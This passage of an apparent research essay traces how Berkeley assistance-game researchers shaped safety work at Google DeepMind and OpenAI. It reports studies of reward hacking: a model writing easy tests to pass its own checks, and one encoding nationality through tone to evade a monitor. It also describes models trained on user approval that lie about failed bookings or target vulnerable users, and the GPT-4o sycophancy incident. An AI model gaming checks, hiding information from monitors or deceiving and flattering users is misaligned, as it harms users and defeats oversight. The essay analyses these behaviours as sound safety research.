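Uncertainty is more distinctive of the lab's work, but there is less evidence that it carried over to Gemini. In the biography, the phrase about maintaining uncertainty appears in the description of the Berkeley work but not in the list for Gemini. Inverse reward design somewhat resembles the penalty in ordinary RLHF for straying too far from the imitation-trained model. But OpenAI used that penalty in InstructGPT two years before Dragan's appointment. The penalty is also fixed and involves no inference about what the designer meant, so the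 resemblance is not evidence that her lab's method reached Gemini.

Dragan has also published work on informed oversight, which requires people to be able to tell what a model is doing and why. The bibliographic database entry *Anca D. Dragan* lists "Chain of Thought Monitorability", a July 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Its subtitle calls this a "new and fragile opportunity". The paper shows that Dragan was involved in oversight research while at Google DeepMind. It pursues an old aim with a new technique, which depends on language models that reason in words, something InterACT's robots did not do.

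On the variety of human values, the only evidence is that Dragan has stated the aim, and researchers elsewhere, including Milli, work on the same problem.

Google DeepMind's best-known safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, has a different intellectual background from reward learning. The company's *Responsibility & Safety* describes it as a set of protocols for staying ahead of severe risks from powerful models. *Inside Google DeepMind's effort to understand its own creations* (Albergotti, May 2024) reported that the company had given new details of systems for catching dangerous leaps in capability. The protocols deal with a model's capabilities rather than with learning what people want it to do, which is the aim of reward learning. A model that had learned its users' wishes perfectly might still be able to help one of them build a weapon. So although the framework is central to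 the company's safety work, we can learn little from it about the influence of reward learning.

Dragan also co-wrote the AGI safety team's research plan of April 2025, which offers better evidence on assistance games than her biography does.

### The lab since 2024

InterACT kept publishing after Dragan left for Google DeepMind. The same database entry credits her with at least 194 papers between 2011 and 2025. Besides the research plan and the paper on monitoring, her 2025 papers include one on planning with language models, one on letting people control recommender systems in ordinary language, and one on training language-model agents to empower humans. She also co-wrote the paper on AssistanceZero, a method for solving assistance games.

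The paper on empowerment develops an interest Dragan had before the appointment. In her Future of Life Institute statement, she listed assistive agents that empower people "without having to infer their intentions". Such an agent tries to increase what a person can do. For example, clearing boxes from a corridor helps a person whichever room they are heading for, so the agent does not need to know their destination. This avoids some of the errors of reward learning, because the agent does not have to guess a goal and risk getting it wrong. But increasing one person's options can reduce another's.

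The papers on empowerment and recommender systems came out in October 2025, twenty months after Dragan's appointment, so the researchers could have done much of the work after she took the job. The lab's research programme therefore probably survived her move in some form, though it shifted towards language models, as the rest of the field did. Dragan still writes "I run the InterACT Lab" in her Underline biography.

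Papers, however, are a poor guide to the state of a laboratory. A professor can appear on a paper after a few conversations or a year of weekly meetings. A publication list also does not show whether the lab has taken new doctoral students since 2024, or whether other professors now advise the existing ones. Students who joined before the appointment could keep the list growing for several years even if nobody replaced them.

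### Dragan's role and the 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026, FAR AI's profile *Anca Dragan* listed her as both Director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind and associate professor at Berkeley. She says her DeepMind job covers the safety of current Gemini models and preparation for stronger ones. Work on the safety of current models must involve post-training, but her biography does not list her as the head of all Gemini post-training, which also makes the model more useful and better at tasks such as coding.

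Alex Turner, a CHAI alumnus whom CHAI still lists at Google DeepMind, resigned in June after more than two years on the company's AI safety team, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Turner said the trigger was an April agreement that let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. He said he had spent months arguing inside the company without result. He objected to how a customer might use the model, a problem that better reward learning would not have solved.

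On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Neither memo mentioned the safety organisation or Dragan.

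In his memo, Kavukcuoglu promised that the mission to build AI responsibly would not change. He said his main focus was delivering the plans for Gemini with "absolute intention and velocity", as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Nolan reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and engineers told her they were working very long hours to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. This pressure to move quickly makes it harder for a safety team to argue for delaying a release, though none of these reports describes Google overruling its safety team.

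Later that month, Google decided to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. Dragan's organisation, AI Safety and Alignment, most likely stayed where it was. Although the headline refers to a safety team, the reports describe a responsibility team and do not name her or her organisation.

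Dragan's teams may well depend on the work of the team that moved. That team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Google turned down some who asked to join research groups that were staying. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* raised the same concerns about access and independence.

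Google's answer was that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products. But in April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams would move from its research division into Google DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". If that reasoning was right, the 2026 move has a drawback, because people who test models need early access to them and a way to reach the engineers who can fix the problems they find. If Dragan's teams stayed, they remained close to the models, but some of the testing they might rely on now belongs to a department with different priorities.

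## Rohin Shah: assistance games and the safety plan of Google DeepMind

Rohin Shah, first author of the research plan that Dragan co-wrote in April 2025, also came from Berkeley. He finished his doctorate in 2020 and joined DeepMind around the end of that year, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out and ahead of the main wave of moves. He belongs with the later cases because he has the longest record of any assistance-game researcher inside a frontier developer and is now senior enough to act on the idea. By June 2026 he was leading Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

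### Shah's research at Berkeley

As a doctoral student, Shah worked with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, three of the four inventors of the assistance game. He also wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research from across the field, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*. He therefore already knew the rival approaches well when he joined a company.

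Filan (2020) interviewed Shah that December, when Shah was about to leave CHAI for DeepMind. They discussed a 2019 paper on learning people's biases that Shah wrote with Noah Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, so a machine that observes someone missing the same train every morning will infer that they want to miss it. Shah and his co-authors tried to have the machine learn people's systematic mistakes and their goals together.

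Lawrence Chan, a CHAI alumnus who worked on the same problems, explains a basic obstacle to this in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. Any behaviour could come from a preference pursued rationally, from a pure bias, or from a mixture of the two. A researcher cannot tell which from behaviour alone, and has to add further assumptions.

Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, looked for a less expensive source of evidence about human preferences than human feedback. Existing methods needed a lot of feedback to learn even simple tasks. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a machine can learn something about what they want by observing those surroundings. For instance, a robot that finds the kitchen knives on a high shelf can guess that somebody wants them out of reach. By 1 January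 2021, when CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) appeared, he was a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team.

### The case for assistance

In 2020 Shah and nine co-authors, including Chan, Dennis and his three senior colleagues, argued for assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. They compared two designs. In reward learning, the form RLHF takes, a system learns a reward function and then separately works out how to maximise it. In an assistance game, a single policy both learns and acts, and it treats the person's wishes as a hidden fact that it can find out more about over time.

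A small example shows why the second design might do better. An assistant works for someone who has one of two equally likely wishes. It earns 10 points for fulfilling the right wish and 0 for fulfilling the wrong one. If it acts at once, it can expect 5 points. If it asks first, it loses 1 point for the interruption but always fulfils the right wish, so it ends up with 9. It therefore asks, although nobody has given it a rule about asking. An assistant that was already 95 per cent sure of the wish would expect 9.5 points from acting at once, so it would act without asking. Asking is the better choice only when the assistant is less than 90 per cent sure.

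A system of the first kind could ask the same question and also earn 9 points. But the two designs would score differently if the person had ten other preferences that didn't affect this job. A system that learns the whole reward function first would ask eleven questions and finish with −1 points, while the assistant would ask only the relevant question and finish with 9.

Choosing questions well does not fully solve this problem. Sadigh and colleagues' algorithm looks for the comparison that rules out the most candidate rewards, but that comparison may only separate candidates that would all have led the machine to do the same thing. The answer then narrows down the reward without changing what the machine does. To identify which questions matter, the system has to plan its actions.

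The assistant can also do useful work before it knows what the person wants. Suppose the person is out for an hour, each hour of delay reduces the score by 1 point, and the first hour of work is the same whichever wish they have. A system that must finish learning before it acts waits for the person to return and ends with 8 points. The assistant does the shared work first, asks when the person returns, and ends with 9.

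These figures assume the person answers correctly. If they are right only 80 per cent of the time, asking is worth 7 points, and at 60 per cent it is worth 5, no better than acting at once. The assistant therefore needs a good model of how people answer, and learning such a model was the difficulty in Shah's 2019 paper.

The other difficulty is computation. This example has two possible wishes, but twenty separate yes-or-no preferences would give more than a million possible reward functions, and the assistant would have to consider how every sequence of questions and actions might turn out under each of them. What someone wants from a language model is much harder to write down than twenty yes-or-no answers.

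### The plan of April 2025

Google DeepMind published its approach to AGI safety on 2 April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) deals with harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. Dragan is the last author, and the core contributors include Alex Turner and Scott Emmons, who both had ties to CHAI. These researchers were well placed to argue for building the company's strategy around assistance games, if they had wanted to.

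The plan is based on the view that very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it favours measures that developers can quickly add to the way they already train models. According to the plan, other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees but are unlikely to be ready in time. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) likewise told the public that AGI "could be here within the coming years". Dragan had once been highly sceptical of such forecasts.

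Shah and colleagues concentrate on two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, and the Frontier Safety Framework covers much of that. Misalignment is when the model itself knowingly does something its developer did not intend. To address misalignment, they propose training the model to have the right aims and limiting the damage if that fails.

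The training depends on human judgement, but people may be unable to judge the work of a system that knows more than they do. Dragan had listed "informed oversight" among her aims, a term the plan defines precisely. If people knew everything the AI knew when it produced its outputs, and always judged those outputs correctly, that would be enough to rule out misalignment. Nobody can do that for a whole system, so the plan is to attempt this one answer at a time, with AI helping people judge each answer.

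The main method is debate. Two copies of a model try to expose flaws in each other's answers, and a person decides which copy has the better argument. For example, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second model points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and decide whether the objection is right. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. This may not always be true, because a dishonest debater can split a false claim into many parts, only one of them false, so that neither debater can tell which.

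Experiments with debate had given mixed results by then. The plan reports two studies in which human debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. In a later study, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In another, training models to debate raised a judge's accuracy by about 4 per cent. The researchers chose debate largely for its theoretical properties, although they passed over other methods for lack of evidence.

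Two further areas of work support this effort. Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. It could expose a model that only appears to have the right aims, though the team says the field has not yet delivered such uses. Monitoring uses cheaper systems to check a model's outputs and send doubtful cases to better ones. The team took the second line of defence further in a June 2026 report that treats AI agents as possible rogue insiders, according to Fortune.

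### What remains of the Berkeley work

None of the plan's main sections is about assistance games. The idea appears in a part on "safer design patterns", under corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. Shah and colleagues cite the original 2016 paper and the 2020 one for the suggestion that an agent which is unsure of its goal, and learns about it from people, would have some of the benefits of corrigibility.

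They then recommend behaviour that an assistance game would also produce. An agent could clarify what the user wants before starting a task, and they cite the 2020 paper again for this point. It could also explain its plans, ask for approval before finalising an expensive purchase, and become more cautious if the user reacts badly.

In the 2020 paper, the assistant asks a question because it has worked out that the answer is worth more than the interruption, whereas in the plan, developers decide that asking is good behaviour and train the model to do it. According to the plan, training a model to be corrigible need not involve changing the algorithm, only choosing the right data and rewards.

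The plan keeps other parts of the Berkeley research as options. Developers could correct for raters' biases if these prove a serious problem, and the plan describes as "ambitious" the approach of learning a model of those biases, as in Shah's 2019 paper. It also suggests that corrections or comments in ordinary language would give developers more information than comparisons alone. It includes Dennis's research on training environments as a way to make agents less overconfident, but warns that the purest versions would reduce performance too much.

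Uncertainty has a larger place in Google DeepMind's safety plan, but it serves a different purpose than in an assistance game, which needs a system that is unsure what the person wants. The plan calls for models that can detect their own uncertainty, so that developers can tell which examples need more training and which outputs need closer review.

Robotics researchers, including Bajcsy and Dragan, developed ways to guarantee that a machine can always fall back on a safe action. The plan cites this research but says it is unclear how to apply it to the open-ended situations that language models face. The plan does not cite Shah's dissertation.

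### MONA

Shah was also the senior author of *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a training method that the plan describes at some length. The method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get dishonestly.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it:

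value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's opinion in their place:

value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing the outcome. An agent trained this way can still learn long plans if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing from a step whose only benefit is a later payoff the overseer did not foresee.

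The researchers tested the method in three settings they built to make cheating possible. The first used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on simple programming problems. The model wrote ten tests for a program and earned a score between 0 and 1 for tests that were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and earned a second score for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The first score did not reward tests for covering the whole problem.

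With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. Its measured score rose while its score on a separate set of good tests stayed low. The MONA model was trained on the same two rewards, but the second did not count towards its test-writing. Its measured score was lower, but its programs were better. The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

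In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time.

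With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. Two applications were identical except that one woman was Welsh and the other English, and each woman earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The model wrote that the Welsh applicant had a very low ratio of debt to income, but that the English applicant's narrow margin needed "careful consideration". When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed and the MONA model's did not change.

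In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment shows that a model can learn to hide information from a monitor during ordinary training, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty taught it to.

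In the third setting, an agent on a grid had to push a box into a hole for 1 point, losing 0.01 for every step. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the agent could put both boxes in the hole and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned this trick, but the MONA agent did not. The researchers calculated the approval from how a well-behaved agent would value each position. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise they found a planning distance at which it did the task without cheating.

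Another test showed that approval protects against hacking only if it reflects whether a step looks good in advance. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result. They passed each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and scored its decision. The cheating came back because the frozen copy also responded to the tone.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that looks up the expected answers. It also stops the agent from learning brilliant strategies that its overseer would not recognise, like the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players in 2016. They call the method "probably unnecessary" for current systems and advise against using it yet.

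In both MONA and the assistance game, a person's judgement guides the machine throughout the task. In the assistance game the machine calculates the value of asking a question, whereas in MONA the overseer has to supply it. In the earlier example, asking loses 1 point now and brings a benefit later. Without the overseer's approval, a MONA agent would get −1 for asking and 5 for acting, so it would never ask. If the overseer judges that asking improves the agent's prospects by 10 points, asking is worth 9 and the agent learns to do it. MONA also seems to descend from different work, since its paper cites a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano for agents that act on approval, but neither the 2016 assistance-game paper nor Shah's own 2020 paper.

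### Why the focus changed

One explanation is that nobody could solve assistance games for language models. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) are trying to change that, and they agree in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored the games only in simple settings because the decision problems are intractable.

Chan had direct experience of this from work he began in 2017 on a version of the game in which the human is still learning what they like. His robot had to track what the human believed about the reward as well as the reward itself, whereas the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original game is unsure only of the reward. Standard methods could handle this only in very small cases, so he trained a neural network to play the game instead. He says in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* that this sidestepped the question of how to build such a model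 of people into a usable algorithm.

Chan writes that by 2022 RLHF had become standard, a much cruder method in which no human acts alongside the machine and the human's own uncertainty is not accounted for. Although he co-authored the 2020 paper, he thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory.

Shah has given a different explanation in online discussions with other researchers. He considers the assistance game a very good framework, and would be keen to develop it if AI were advancing through programs that plan and search explicitly, because an engineer can write uncertainty about the person's wishes into such a program. But companies build AI by training large neural networks. Training searches for a program that scores well, and the reasoning is done by that program, which nobody designed.

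For an assistance game to make such a system safe, the trained network would have to be unsure what people want and keep learning from them. But training only shapes how the network behaves on the examples it sees. One network might ask a question because it is unsure of the answer, and another because questions tended to earn a good rating. The two could behave identically throughout training and then differ in a new situation.

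A faster algorithm would not remove this problem, so computational difficulty is at most half of the explanation. Shah's research had moved in the same direction by 2022, when he and six colleagues published *Goal Misgeneralization*. Its subtitle, "Why correct specifications aren't enough for correct goals", describes a problem that reward learning cannot fix. A robot trained in kitchens where the bin always stands by the door may learn to take rubbish to the door, even though its reward for using the bin was correct.

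The same objection applies to the plan's own substitute. A model trained to ask for approval may also have learned only to look cooperative, and Shah and colleagues say only that they hope a truly corrigible model will stay corrigible in new situations. They also rely on interpretability, which might reveal what a network has learned, and on monitoring in case it has learned the wrong thing. Shah's doubts about assistance games largely explain why the plan needs both.

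On the other reading, Google DeepMind absorbed the idea into its practice. The citations partly support this, since the company's safety plan, which Shah co-wrote, credits his university work for specific recommendations. This documented reuse is stronger evidence than any that links Dragan's inverse reward design to Gemini. However, the plan describes itself as a research agenda, so it cannot show that anyone trained Gemini this way. A sensible designer might also reach the same recommendations without any game theory. Shah and his co-authors remark that current agents are unreliable enough to need many of these check-ins anyway.

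On balance, Google DeepMind's researchers adopted the assistance game's description of how a helpful system should behave but set aside the mechanism that was supposed to produce that behaviour. The loss matters most in situations the developers did not anticipate. An assistant that weighs the value of asking a question can still do so in those situations, whereas a trained model has to carry over a habit from the cases its developers chose.

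## Micah Carroll: from research on changing preferences to OpenAI's safety team

In an assistance game, the machine starts out not knowing the person's preferences, which stay fixed while it learns them. Micah Carroll, a doctoral student of Dragan and Russell at Berkeley, studied what happens when preferences change, especially when the machine changes them. He joined OpenAI before finishing his degree.

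### The dates of the move

According to Wonderfest's *Micah Carroll*, Carroll received a statistics degree from Berkeley in 2019, interned at CHAI and was in the second year of his doctorate in 2022, so he must have started it in 2020 or 2021. A November 2024 paper lists Berkeley as his only affiliation. By December 2025, *Micah Carroll*, his profile on the website of MATS, the training programme for safety researchers where Filan works, listed him on OpenAI's safety team and on leave from Berkeley. He probably joined OpenAI between those two dates.

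In January 2026, Carroll's website still listed him as a fifth-year doctoral student and did not mention OpenAI. However, its list of publications also left out the November 2024 paper, so he had probably not updated the page for some time.

He does not seem to have finished the degree since. In June 2026 MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* still listed him as on leave, and in September CHAI still listed him as a current student. Neither site reliably records recent changes, but no source reports that he graduated.

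### When a machine can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier request or her current one, but not both.

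The problem is worse if developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health may leave her more satisfied than reminding her to eat vegetables, so the assistant learns to soothe her. Alice ends up content with her diet, an outcome that might have horrified her when she asked for help.

The usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. Carroll and his co-authors, who include Dragan and Russell, replace the single reward function with a family of them. Each has a label θ, which stands for everything that affects how the person judges things, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The rule for what happens next becomes

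P(next situation, next θ | situation, θ, action)

Carroll and his co-authors use a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which an action can change the person's reward function as well as the world. The reward function's parameters, θ, can be treated as part of the state, like the position of a robot, but this doesn't settle which θ should be used to judge the machine's behaviour. A robot in an assistance game has solved its main problem once it knows θ, whereas this machine could know θ at every moment and still have no agreed goal.

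Their main example is a recommender system that can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He dislikes them at first, so the first day of them is worth −100 to him. That day turns him into a believer, and each further day is worth +100 to him. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to disliking them. To calculate totals, we can assume that a day without conspiracy theories is worth 0 to him whether or not he is a believer.

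Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning generally count clicks and other engagement as they happen, which amounts to scoring each day by Bob's preferences on that day. Showing him conspiracy theories then scores −100 over one day, 0 over two, 100 over three and 800 over ten, while leaving him alone always scores 0. A system that plans at least three days ahead will therefore make Bob a conspiracy theorist, even though nobody programmed it to persuade him.

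Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version of this for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If the changed person can give a higher average reward in the long run than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

A system that plans only one day ahead leaves Bob alone, but it has no reason to avoid clickbait. Suppose a clickbait video is worth 10 points to a trusting user and an ordinary video 6, but after clickbait the user loses trust and gets only 2 from each later video. A system that considers only the next video chooses clickbait, even though over three videos, starting with clickbait brings 14 points and showing only ordinary videos brings 18. A longer horizon gives the system a reason to avoid clickbait but also a reason to convert Bob, so no single horizon is safe in both cases.

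### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and his co-authors then compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts. The table shows each one applied to Bob over ten days, starting from his original self.

| Notion | Preferences that count | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | Converted, for a score of 800 | Pays the system to make people easier to satisfy |
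| Final reward | Those he has at the end, applied to the whole period | Converted, for a score of 1,000 | Ignores every objection he had earlier |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Left alone | Locks in early preferences, and can make his later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at each moment without the system | Left alone | Gives up on helping him develop better preferences, and can still change them for the worse |
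| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Left alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, for the next step only | Left alone | Chooses clickbait, and cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on which Bob they choose | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change him |
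| Unambiguous improvement | All those he could come to have, none of which may rate the system as worse than inaction | Left alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Serving Bob's initial preferences seems right only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he started out as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he lost interest. Asking him again later might not help, because a believer would ask to remain one.

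It can also fail in the opposite direction. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him to become one. He then dislikes the life, which is worth −10 to him at every step, but the assistant keeps him in it because the assistant is serving preferences he no longer has. The same thing can happen under natural shifts and privileged reward.

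Unambiguous improvement, the researchers' own test, guarantees that the system leaves no version of the person worse off than if it had done nothing. But showing Bob a single conspiracy theory takes 100 points from his original self, so the system can never show him one. In settings where nothing passes this test, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

Carroll and his coauthors classify RLHF as similar to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. RLHF also resembles myopic reward if each answer is scored separately.

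This comparison does not rule out a ninth notion that works. The examples are tiny, and in them a person's different selves disagree sharply. Unambiguous improvement would permit much more for someone whose tastes shift only a little. Unambiguous improvement also requires a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to supply for a recommender that has to put something on the screen. The researchers assumed that the reward functions and how they change are known. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because even perfect information would not remove the choice between selves.

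The mathematics does not settle that choice either. Bob's numbers would also fit someone who hates running on the first day and loves it afterward, and few people would object to a coach who got them through that first day. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

### Training a chatbot on users' approval

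Carroll proposed his next project to Marcus Williams and another MATS fellow. Williams ran most of the experiments, and Carroll did most of the writing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied what a language model learns when its training rewards approval from users instead of paid raters. Companies have good reason to train models this way, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free and show what their customers like.

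The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. The researchers selected the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings, trained the model to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that needs only individual answers marked good or bad, rather than the comparisons between answers that RLHF needs.

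The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 starting prompts. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In the second, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the model learned to report a successful booking or talk the user out of the trip. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, it learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. The original model had almost always behaved well, with some exceptions in the third setting, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

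All these simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible when a booking fails and nobody can see it, but many people in therapy would rather hear a hard truth. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups, one described as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the other as independent. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in it while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

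Training on average ratings protects a small group of users only if the model cannot tell them apart from the others. Suppose that 98 of 100 users rate good advice 6 and encouragement 2, while the other two rate good advice 2 and encouragement 9. Giving everyone good advice earns 592 points, and giving everyone encouragement earns 214. Giving the 98 good advice and the other two encouragement earns 606, so the two users' ratings determine how the model treats them without changing how it treats anyone else.

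In this experiment, the model could easily tell users apart because it had a description of each one. But Williams and colleagues got similar results when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, and real chatbots get information about their users from conversation and stored memories. A model trained with paid raters usually has no information about the person who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

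To prevent the harm, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

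Standard tests often failed to detect the damage. On two tests for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with people) and one for offensive language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. The model that had learned to target 2 per cent of therapy users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores of models that were still harmful.

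When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. The model had not reasoned privately during training, so the rewards seem to have changed its reasoning as well as its replies. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent.

The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers chose the 2 per cent figure and wrote the instructions that made those users reward harm. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn during training to identify a vulnerable minority, but not how many real users would reward such behaviour. It also covered conversations of only one or two turns,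 because training became unstable with longer ones.

### The flattering GPT-4o

Five months after that paper appeared, an OpenAI update caused the same kind of problem with real users. The company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

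The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an independent account from July 2025, describes sycophancy more generally as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased it because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations added to the effect.

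OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when other test results look good.

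In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Carroll's theoretical paper gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Optimising for long-term satisfaction would penalise flattery that people come to resent, as it penalises clickbait, but it would also reward slower influence that leaves people permanently satisfied, as with Alice and her diet.

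Both the incident and the experiment involved rewards based on users' approval, and in both cases the usual tests failed to reveal the problem. But OpenAI described a general change in the model's manner rather than harm aimed at a few vulnerable users, and user clicks were only one of several likely causes. If 2 per cent of OpenAI's 500 million weekly users at the time had been vulnerable, that would have been 10 million people, but neither OpenAI nor the researchers estimated the real share.

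None of this shows that the research influenced OpenAI. Neither post mentions it, and OpenAI had apparently not acted on the warning when it released the update. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the project free use of their models, but this does not mean that anyone at OpenAI applied the findings. There is also no evidence that the incident led OpenAI to hire Carroll, who may have joined before or after it.

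### Carroll's work at OpenAI

According to his profile, Carroll's doctorate was about "influenceable humans", and his interests at OpenAI are deception, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them) and monitorability (how easily an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour). In June 2026 MATS listed his area as safety oversight research.

At OpenAI, Carroll was the corresponding author of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. Its first author, Marcus Williams, had also moved to OpenAI. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, remove the old model's last reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how common each will be after release.

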